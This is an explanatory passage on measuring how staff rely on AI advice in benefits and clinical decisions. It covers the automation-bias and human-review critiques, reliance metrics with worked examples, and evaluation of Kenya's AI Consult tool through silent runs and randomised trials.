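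The division of duties also leaves a gap. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't deal properly with how design and context cause automation bias. A developer can warn users about over-reliance, but it can't stop an agency from setting a target of 60 decisions a day. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could reasonably include enough time to check the AI's output, although the article doesn't mention time.

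A right to contest a decision is also of limited use without evidence. Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, some of them about government benefits, in *Beyond Explanation*. Among the disputes that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases get that far, so it does not show that access causes people to win. But a claimant who learns only that their risk score was 0.73 cannot check it, and neither can an official who reviews the case with the same information.

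### Whether people can do the review that the law assumes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people often can't do what the policies require, such as judging an algorithm's output accurately and overriding it when it is wrong. Requiring review can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe and shifting the blame from the agency that bought it to the official who failed to correct it.

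Three benefits scandals show that a formal right to review can achieve little, and that a system can do serious damage when nobody reviews its decisions.

From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and then claimed benefits for six months with no income would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight throughout. Unless they could prove otherwise, the system raised a debt. Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, no official had to check the calculation before the debt notice went out. Staff could reassess a debt, but usually only if the person challenged it and found old payslips.

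Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of unemployment insurance fraud between 2013 and 2015. It searched for discrepancies in their records and sent them questionnaires. If they did not reply in time, it could issue a finding of fraud and a heavy penalty without staff reviewing the case. The agency later found that 85% of the about 40,000 fraud findings made by the system alone were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had taken some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but the figures suggest that human involvement prevented many false accusations and still let many through.

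In the Dutch childcare benefits case, the tax authority used a model to score applications for risk, and officials manually checked the highest-scoring ones. The officials could ask parents for documents and stop the payments, but they could not see why the model had given a family a high score. They also normally had little power to reduce a penalty they thought was unfair. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, parents who had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution might have to repay the whole year's benefit.

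Green's critics can reply that review sometimes works, and that organisations can design and test it. The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County noticed many of the scores that were too low, because they knew the job and could open the underlying records. In the second trial of AI-trained physicians, accuracy cues reduced the harm from wrong advice. Neither group caught every error, but both results are evidence against the idea that people are generally incapable of oversight.

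This reply is compatible with much of Green's proposal that agencies should have to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The disagreement is mostly about what to assume when there is no evidence. Green's position seems safer for benefits and clinical decisions, because the experiments so far show that review can fail badly even among trained professionals. An agency could test its reviewers on files with known mistakes, using the same screen and seven minutes they will have at work. If they catch 40% of the wrongful refusals, the agency has to decide whether to still use the tool, knowing that the other 60% will reach claimants.

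## Measuring whether staff rely on the AI correctly

To find out whether staff use a tool well, organisations usually look first at how often staff make the right final decision. This matters most to patients and clients, but it can improve even if staff have become worse at judging the tool's advice.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases. Staff accept half of its advice more or less at random, so half of their decisions are right. One type of explanation makes them accept 30% of the advice, and another makes them accept 90%. Their accuracy rises to 60% with either explanation.

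| Out of 100 cases | Staff accept 30% | Staff accept 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 30 | 60 |
| Right advice rejected | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30 | 0 |

When an AI gives the right advice in 70 of 100 cases, staff who rely on it too much can be exactly as accurate as staff who rely on it too little. Staff who accept 90% of the advice accept all 30 of the AI's mistakes, and all 10 of their overrides are wrong. They are more accurate than before only because they now follow a fairly good tool more often. Staff who accept 30% catch every mistake but also reject 40 right answers. Both groups decide 60 cases correctly, but the first needs help spotting wrong advice and the second needs help recognizing right advice.

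Someone who copies every answer from an AI tool scores as well as the tool does alone, so the better the tool, the less the combined score shows about the person using it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for employers who let job candidates use an AI during tests. It recommends measuring how well the AI does alone on each test question, and repeating this whenever the model changes. A hospital or benefits office can do the same with its test cases.

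A team can also beat its AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person accepts 7 of its answers at random, the person has an 18% chance of getting more answers right than the AI.

### What to record

To see what the advice changed, an organisation needs to know what staff thought before they saw it:

1. The staff member answers the case alone and rates their confidence.
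2. The software shows the AI's advice.
3. The staff member gives a final answer and rates their confidence again.
4. Someone later establishes the right answer.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Both were right and staff kept their answer |
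| Right | Right | Wrong | Staff gave up a right answer that the AI supported |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Staff kept a right answer against wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Staff corrected a mistake after right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Staff corrected a mistake that the AI shared |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nobody found the right answer |

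In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure reliance only in the four patterns where either the person or the AI was right and the other was wrong, because agreement between them doesn't show that the advice changed anything.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the software should store each answer as well as whether it was right. Otherwise, if a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another that the AI suggested, the data will show only that both were wrong, and not that the physician followed bad advice.

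### The main measures

The rates of the two errors are:

- over-reliance rate = right first answers that staff gave up for wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice
- under-reliance rate = wrong first answers that staff kept against right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Schemmer and colleagues count the successes in the same cases instead:

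- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that staff corrected after right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers that staff kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance is therefore 100% minus the under-reliance rate, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus the over-reliance rate.

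Suppose that staff answer 200 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Staff alone are right in 140 of 200 cases (70%), and the AI is right in 150 (75%). With the AI's advice, staff are right in 146 (73%), so the AI helps them a little, but they would do better by always following its advice. If they always knew when to rely on the AI and when to rely on their own judgment, they would be right in 180 cases (90%).

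The over-reliance rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%, and the under-reliance rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Relative AI reliance is 40% and relative self-reliance is 67%. Rejecting correct advice therefore appears to be the bigger problem. A manager who knew only that staff with the tool did worse than the tool alone might not know whether to encourage them to use it more or less.

Staff were too reluctant to change their answers, and there is also little evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 40% of the time if it was right and 33% of the time if it was wrong. With only 70 disagreements, that 7-point gap could easily be chance. Persuading staff to switch more often would help only because the AI happened to be right in 40 of those disagreements.

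The same comparison changes the interpretation of Schemmer's experiment, in which 200 people recruited online judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They received AI advice that was right half the time, and some also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

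People who saw only the AI's advice switched to it in 29.6% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong, so they seem to have switched at much the same rate whatever the quality of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the relative self-reliance of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but someone who never switched would score 100%. Among people who also saw highlighted words, the gap between the two switching rates grew to about 8 points, though the improvement in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

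Combining the two rates into a single score can hide this. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 points. But people correctly overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. An organisation should report both rates and the number of cases behind each.

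Those numbers are often small. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues point out in *Under what influence* that rates like Schemmer's use only some of the cases, so they are less certain. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the over-reliance rate is about 19% to 51%. Narrowing it to 10 points either side would take about 85 cases in which staff start out right and the AI is wrong, which means recording nearly 600 cases in total. If a few people supply most of the answers, more cases will be needed.

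### Advice that is a number

When the advice is a number, such as a client's income or a patient's chance of readmission, staff can move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

- weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a caseworker estimates that a client with irregular work earns $1,600 a month, then sees the AI's estimate of $2,000 and settles on $1,700. The caseworker moved $100 of the $400 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the caseworker ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure. The weight can't be calculated if the first estimate already matched the advice. For yes-or-no answers it can only be 0 or 1, so it adds nothing to a count of how often staff switched.

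The best weight to give the AI depends on how its errors compare with the caseworker's. If their errors are unrelated and typically the same size, a weight of 0.5 will give the most accurate estimates on average. If the errors are still unrelated but the AI's are typically half as large, the best weight is 0.8. The example caseworker's weight of 0.25 is too low in both cases, but the office can find that out only by comparing past estimates with clients' true incomes.

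### Six studies of medical diagnosis

The studies pooled in *Calibrating Reliance* all recorded each participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer. More than 300 medical professionals read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and three kinds of endoscopy video, with advice from an AI that was right in 70% to 80% of cases. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 28% of the time.

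Their average score for appropriate reliance was also 28%, which *Calibrating Reliance* classes as poor. One might conclude that they relied on the AI wrongly in the other 72% of cases, but the score has an unusual definition. It is the share of all cases in which staff did one of these things:

- corrected a mistake after right advice
- kept a right answer against wrong advice
- corrected a mistake that the AI shared
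- kept a mistake that the AI shared, but became less confident in it
- kept a right answer that the AI shared, and became more confident in it

When the physician and the AI are both right, the case counts only if the physician's confidence rises. A physician who is already certain cannot become more confident, so the score falls when the AI agrees with their correct diagnosis.

Changes in confidence can have a large effect on the score. Suppose that in the 200-case example, confidence rises in 30 of the 110 cases that staff and the AI both got right and falls in 5 of the 20 that both got wrong. The score is (16 + 20 + 5 + 30) ÷ 200, or about 36%. If confidence rose in 90 of the 110 cases instead, the score would be about 66%, although every decision would be the same. Staff who resolved all 70 disagreements correctly would score only 35% if agreement never changed their confidence.

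Confidence is still worth recording. A physician who becomes less sure of a wrong diagnosis may order another test, even if their recorded answer doesn't change. But an organisation will learn more if it reports changes in confidence separately from changes in decisions.

Some of the pooled results also differ within the paper. The average gain in accuracy is 2 points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results. The paper measures each kind of error with an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means that staff made the error more often than they avoided it. Converted from logarithms, the ratio for over-reliance is 0.16 in the text and 0.22 in the table, and the ratio for under-reliance is 1.8 and 2.0, respectively. Under-reliance is more common in both sets of figures, but the exact ratios are uncertain.

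Campagner and colleagues analysed the same four kinds of diagnosis as *Calibrating Reliance*, and the two papers share two researchers. Campagner and colleagues report an appropriate reliance score of 52% for the ECG study, compared with 17% in *Calibrating Reliance*, but the scores for the MRI study are nearly the same (28% and 27%). *Calibrating Reliance* has confidence results for only five of its six studies, so the papers may have handled missing ratings differently. Until someone explains the difference in the ECG scores, hospitals shouldn't use the score to compare tools.

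Their analysis is more useful for distinguishing agreement with the AI from influence by it. In the MRI study, radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 71% of cases, but the radiologists had switched to its answer in only 3%. In nearly all the matching cases, they had already chosen that answer before seeing the AI's advice.

### Comparing staff with an ideal user

In the 200-case example, staff who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would be 90% accurate. That standard may be unfair, because the case file may not show which answer is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fairer one, which compares staff with an ideal user who sees the same case, first answer and advice, and knows how often staff and the AI are each right in cases of that kind.

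Suppose the 70 disagreements in the example concern two kinds of income.

| Kind of income | Disagreements | AI right | Staff right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Self-employment | 30 | 8 | 22 |

An ideal user would follow the AI on wages and keep their own first answer on self-employment, and would be right in 54 of the 70 disagreements. Adding the 110 cases that both the user and the AI got right gives 164 out of 200, or 82%. Always following the AI gives 150, so with this information human judgement could add at most 14 right answers.

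The staff in the example got 146 cases right, 18 fewer than the ideal user. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Staff switched to the AI's answer 26 times, while the ideal user would have switched 40 times. An ideal user limited to 26 switches would make them all on wage cases and get about 156 right, so the reliance loss is about 8 cases. The other 10 are discrimination loss.

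Dividing the loss this way helps an organisation choose a remedy. Telling staff to trust the AI more could recover some of the 8 cases. Staff need to know that the AI is good at wages and bad at self-employment to recover the other 10.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse the law school admission questions in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

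In another experiment, people judged hotel reviews, and the AI was so much more accurate than they were that even an ideal user combining both sets of answers would have done little better than the AI alone. No display could therefore have produced much complementarity. An organisation with past data can calculate this potential gain before it pays for a trial.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an ideal user never does worse with AI than without it, because they can ignore advice that doesn't help. If staff make worse decisions with a tool, the cause is therefore how they use its advice or the time the tool takes from other work.

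The main difficulty is deciding which cases are of the same kind. If every X-ray is its own kind, the ideal user in effect knows which side was right each time, and the standard rises back to perfect choice, or 90% in the example. If the groups are too broad, the standard is too low because it leaves out clues that staff could have used. Guo and colleagues calculate the standard both ways to get an upper and a lower limit, which may be far apart with only a few hundred cases.

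### When staff don't record a first answer

In an AI-first workflow there is no first answer, so an organisation can't calculate the over-reliance and under-reliance rates above. If it knows the right answers, it can still measure how much right and wrong advice staff accept. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues show that three totals are enough: how often the AI is right, how often the final decision is right, and how often the two match. Their equations give:

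- right advice accepted, as a share of all cases = (AI accuracy + final accuracy + share of decisions that match the AI − 100%) ÷ 2

In the 200-case example, final decisions match the AI's advice in 156 cases, or 78%. Using the formula, staff accepted correct advice in (75 + 73 + 78 − 100) ÷ 2 = 63% of all cases, or 126 cases. That is 84% of the 150 cases where the AI was right. In the other 30 matching cases, staff accepted wrong advice, which is 60% of the 50 cases where the AI was wrong.

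Among the cases where staff's first answer differed from the AI's, the over-reliance rate was 33% and the under-reliance rate was 60%. The figures above, calculated without first answers, make over-reliance look like the main problem because staff accepted 60% of wrong advice and rejected only 16% of right advice. The difference comes from the 130 cases where staff and the AI agreed from the start. Staff already had the right answer in 110 of them, so including these cases overstates how well staff accept right advice. In the other 20, staff would have been wrong without the AI, but each case still counts as accepting wrong advice.

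Researchers use the same names for both kinds of rate. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged reliance by the final answer alone and ten used Schemmer's definitions. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from two studies should first check which cases each study counted.

Rates calculated without staff's first answers are still useful for comparing displays between randomly assigned groups, because the groups should know about the same amount on their own.

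Asking staff for a first answer can also change the behaviour the organisation wants to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people classified everyday images. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted less of it and were less accurate than those who saw it immediately. An office where staff normally see the AI's advice first could collect first answers on a random sample of cases, but should expect staff to rely on the AI somewhat less in that sample.

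### When nobody knows the right answer

Most of these measures also need a known right answer.

| Measure | Needs a first answer | Needs the right answer | Result in the 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that match the AI | No | No | 78% |
| Share of disagreements in which staff switch | Yes | No | 37% |
| Weight of advice (numbers only) | Yes | No | – |
| Final accuracy | No | Yes | 73% |
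| Share of right and wrong advice accepted | No | Yes | 84% and 60% |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance rates | Yes | Yes | 33% and 60% |
| Shortfall from an ideal user | Yes | Yes | 18 cases |

This is a particular problem for benefits agencies, whose audits miss wrong refusals. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, study the same problem in bail hearings, where a court can't observe how a defendant would have behaved if the judge had decided differently. They show that if judges receive AI advice in randomly chosen cases, researchers can still work out whether the advice increased or reduced errors.

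Suppose government caseworkers are deciding 2,000 benefits applications, and their agency shows them an AI's recommendation on a random 1,000. Each half should contain about the same number of ineligible applicants, even though nobody knows the number.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 200 | 230 | +30 |
| Wrong approvals, estimated from audits | 50 | 40 | −10 |
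| Wrong refusals | unknown | unknown | +20 |

With the AI, caseworkers approved 10 fewer ineligible people, so they must have refused about 10 more of them. The other 20 extra refusals must have been of eligible people. Total errors rose by 10, but an agency that looked only at its audits would think the tool had reduced errors. Real figures would also need a margin of error.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in randomly selected bail hearings. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when it was shown, but the error rate did not change significantly. Measuring only agreement would have made the tool look successful.

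This method can show whether a tool changes the number of errors, but not whether staff were wrong to follow or reject particular advice. The agency needs experts to work out the right answer in individual files to judge that. If it has recorded staff's first answers, the experts can concentrate on the files where those answers differ from the AI's, which means 70 files instead of 200 in the example. They should also review a sample of the other files, because staff and the AI may make the same mistakes. The experts should record their own answers before seeing the AI's. If the AI's answer sways them, they will mark some wrong advice as right, and staff who followed that advice will appear to have relied on the AI correctly.

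## Testing the collaboration before and during live use

An organisation can use written cases, old files or the live service to measure how people rely on an AI tool. Tests on written cases are quick and put nobody at risk, but they leave out patients, clients and the pressure of a working day. A live trial includes all of these, but it takes months and exposes people to the tool's mistakes. It makes sense to start with the quicker, safer tests and run a live trial only if the tool passes them.

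| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of the AI alone | How often the AI is right on prepared cases | How staff respond to its advice |
| Vignettes with seeded errors | Whether staff catch mistakes and accept right advice | Real working conditions and consequences |
| Replay of historical cases | How staff and AI do on the organisation's own files | Facts that nobody recorded at the time |
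| Silent running | How the AI does on today's cases, and how often it would interrupt | What staff would do with the advice |
| Randomised trial in the live service | Whether decisions and outcomes change | Often, why they changed |

### From benchmark to silent running

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLMs with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by local nurses. Six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. For agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the LLMs averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The LLMs scored higher in nine of the eleven categories. However, more than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand in a workshop. A doctor who leaves an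 obvious step out of a written answer may still take it with a patient present.

A benchmark is most useful with a pass mark, such as the break-even accuracy for routine benefits questions. A tool that scores below the pass mark needs more work before any caseworker sees it.

The benchmark also provides material for the second test, because the tool's wrong answers on it are real mistakes. Researchers can show each vignette with right advice to some staff and with wrong advice to others, as in the SNAP chatbot experiment. They usually have to include more errors than the tool makes in practice, because if a tool is wrong on one case in ten, a physician who reads 20 vignettes will see only about two mistakes.

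The results then need reweighting to match the tool's actual error rate. Suppose physicians are right on 90% of vignettes with correct advice and 40% of those with wrong advice. They will score 65% in a test where half the advice is wrong, but 85% with a tool that is wrong one time in ten. Even the 85% may be inaccurate, because physicians who have just seen many errors are probably more suspicious than they would be at work.

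The Colorado trial replayed old claims. Old files are as messy as new ones, which makes them more realistic than vignettes. But a file contains only what the original staff asked about, so a replay can't show what a better question would have uncovered. The organisation also has to remove everything dated after the decision, or the AI may find the answer in a later letter.

In silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow evaluation, the AI analyses live cases but the people making decisions don't see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe a lack of evidence on how medical AI performs in the hospitals that use it. Silent trials can supply that evidence. Practice varies widely, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines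 for running them. Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, called the lack of guidance "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

Silent running can reveal technical problems that small tests miss. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, tested its AI Consult tool extensively before giving it to clinicians. Once dozens of clinicians were using it at once, it became so slow that advice often arrived too late. A silent run at full volume would probably have exposed this earlier.

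Running a tool silently also creates an ethical problem. During a 2025 study, AI Consult ran silently for clinicians who did not have access to it. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool raised several red alerts that nobody could see. An infant also died in the group whose clinicians did have access, at a time when red alerts were not appearing reliably. Before a silent run starts, the organisation should decide whether someone outside the care team will read the most urgent alerts and step in. Stepping in is worthwhile even though it makes those cases less useful as a record of unaided care.

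### The arms a trial needs

A full test of complementarity has three arms: staff alone, AI alone, and both together. Many studies leave out the AI-alone arm.

Adding an AI-alone arm takes almost no extra work when the test uses vignettes or old files. In a live service, letting the AI treat patients or refuse benefits without staff may be illegal or unsafe. The organisation can instead run the AI silently on the cases in the staff-alone arm, save its answers and have experts grade them later. This only approximates how the AI would perform alone, because it works from notes that staff have written. If a clinician never asked about chest pain, the AI lacks that information too, and its answer is worse as a result.

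Trials of advice tools often randomise staff instead of patients. A clinician who learns from an alert about one patient will remember it with the next, so splitting the same clinician's patients between the arms would reduce the measured difference between the arms. However, randomising staff means the trial needs more patients.

Two sets of medical reporting guidelines help readers judge the results. DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies of AI decision support in live care, and emphasises how people use the tool and what goes wrong. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Researchers who follow it state which version of the AI they tested, how data went in and advice came out, what skills users needed, and how they analysed errors. Both guidelines concern what a report should contain, so a badly designed study can still follow them fully. A benefits agency could use most of the same items.

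### Penda's first studies of AI Consult

The Kenyan research on AI Consult covers most of these stages, but in a different order. Clinicians were using the first version by February 2024, and the benchmark by Mwaniki and colleagues came more than a year later.

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. In the first version of the decision support system, they pressed a button to ask for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and clinicians had fully or partly adopted it in 67 of those. In 118 consultations, the advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes, but this was only about one in five of the consultations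 where the notes contained a risk. A follow-up found no patients injured by the potentially harmful advice.

In 62% of the consultations, clinicians changed nothing after reading the advice. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to interrupt only when it detected a likely problem. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o checks the notes in the background. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell offers advice the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious concern before continuing.

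Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an AI tool's alert helped a clinician, though one case can't show how often this happens. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) tested the new version in a quality-improvement study of 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it.

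| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

With AI Consult, one visit in 18 avoided a diagnostic error and one in 14 avoided a treatment error. Together with the relative reductions, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The improvement is worthwhile, but physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult. Of the visits that ended with a green tick for the diagnosis, 20.5% still had a diagnostic error.

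The physicians rated visits from the notes. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic or treatment error was only modestly better than chance. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have earned better ratings for the same care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

The study found no clear benefit to patients. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.234), but roughly 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients can also be poor judges of their treatment. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

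### The randomised trial

The trial began four days after the quality-improvement study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026).

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in decided which events counted as failures.

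| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the data are consistent with anything from a large benefit to slight harm. The tool did improve the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

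Better notes don't necessarily mean better care. Clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been partly rating the LLM's own text. The researchers found little change in the specific actions they examined. Among feverish patients, for example, clinicians made the right decision about antibiotics 42% of the time with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

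The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. Penda has only about 100 clinical officers, so many in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt, which suggests they had learned from it. If they kept those habits after losing access, the two groups would have been more alike than the researchers intended.

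### Why the crude and adjusted results disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), but the adjusted odds ratio indicates fewer failures with AI Consult. Michigan Public reported the adjusted result, a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates.

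This can happen when the two groups work in different places. Suppose a trial takes place in two clinics, and patients at Clinic A are sicker.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 84 failures in 3,500 patients (2.4%) | 60 in 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 in 500 (0.8%) | 20 in 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 88 in 4,000 (2.2%) | 80 in 4,000 (2.0%) |

The AI group's failure rate is a fifth lower in each clinic but higher overall, because most of the group's patients come from the clinic where failures are common. An adjusted analysis compares patients within the same clinic, so it shows the benefit.

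The Kenyan groups were badly unbalanced in this way. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but differences between clinics are the most likely cause. Differences between individual clinicians could also contribute, since the model adjusts for those too.

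The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model and still doesn't establish a benefit. A trial can avoid most of this problem by randomising staff within each clinic or office, as Penda did in the quality-improvement study.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424, about 92% in total. They judged it at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases and were neutral about the other 40.

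Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewing physicians judged the clinician's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716 (71.6%). Even if all 195 cases of full compliance were unjustified, the other 521 unjustified responses must have been cases where clinicians followed the advice only partly or not at all. In the reviewers' opinion, under-reliance was therefore by far the more common mistake.

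The reviewers may have been too harsh. They worked from records, whereas the clinician had seen the patient and may have known that a test was unavailable or that the patient couldn't pay for it. Someone who has just rated advice as appropriate is also likely to think that ignoring it was wrong. A fairer review would ask some physicians to judge the clinician's decision without seeing the AI's advice.

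If the reviewers were broadly right, clinicians in the trial often left some or all of the tool's advice unused. The trial is a fair test of whether installing AI Consult helps patients, but not of whether following its advice would.

Clinicians may have used the tool more in the earlier study because Penda encouraged them to. From March 2025, Penda coached clinicians individually and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda also fixed the tool's speed in that first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the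 tool during the trial. A trial comparing no tool, the tool alone, and the tool with coaching could measure what coaching adds.

### How many patients a trial needs

The researchers had planned to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Few tools halve the failure rate, so a smaller target, such as a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, is more realistic. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

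- patients per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. With 0.020 and 0.015, the result is 7.85 × 0.034375 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per arm.

This assumes that every patient provides independent information. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, because some clinicians are better than others or see sicker people. The intra-cluster correlation measures how much of the variation in outcomes lies between clinicians. To allow for it, the researcher multiplies the sample by:

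- design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

With 91 patients per clinician, about as many as in the Kenyan trial, and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The trial then needs about 20,500 patients per arm, or 41,000 in total, and about 450 clinicians. The Kenyan trial had less than a quarter as many of each.

At this correlation, a trial needs at least 108 clinicians per arm, no matter how many patients each clinician sees. Penda would have needed partners to run a trial of that size.

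Rare outcomes require even larger trials. Hospital stays and deaths are uncommon in primary care, where many patients recover whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. MASAI could use cancers as its outcome because it enrolled more than 100,000 women.

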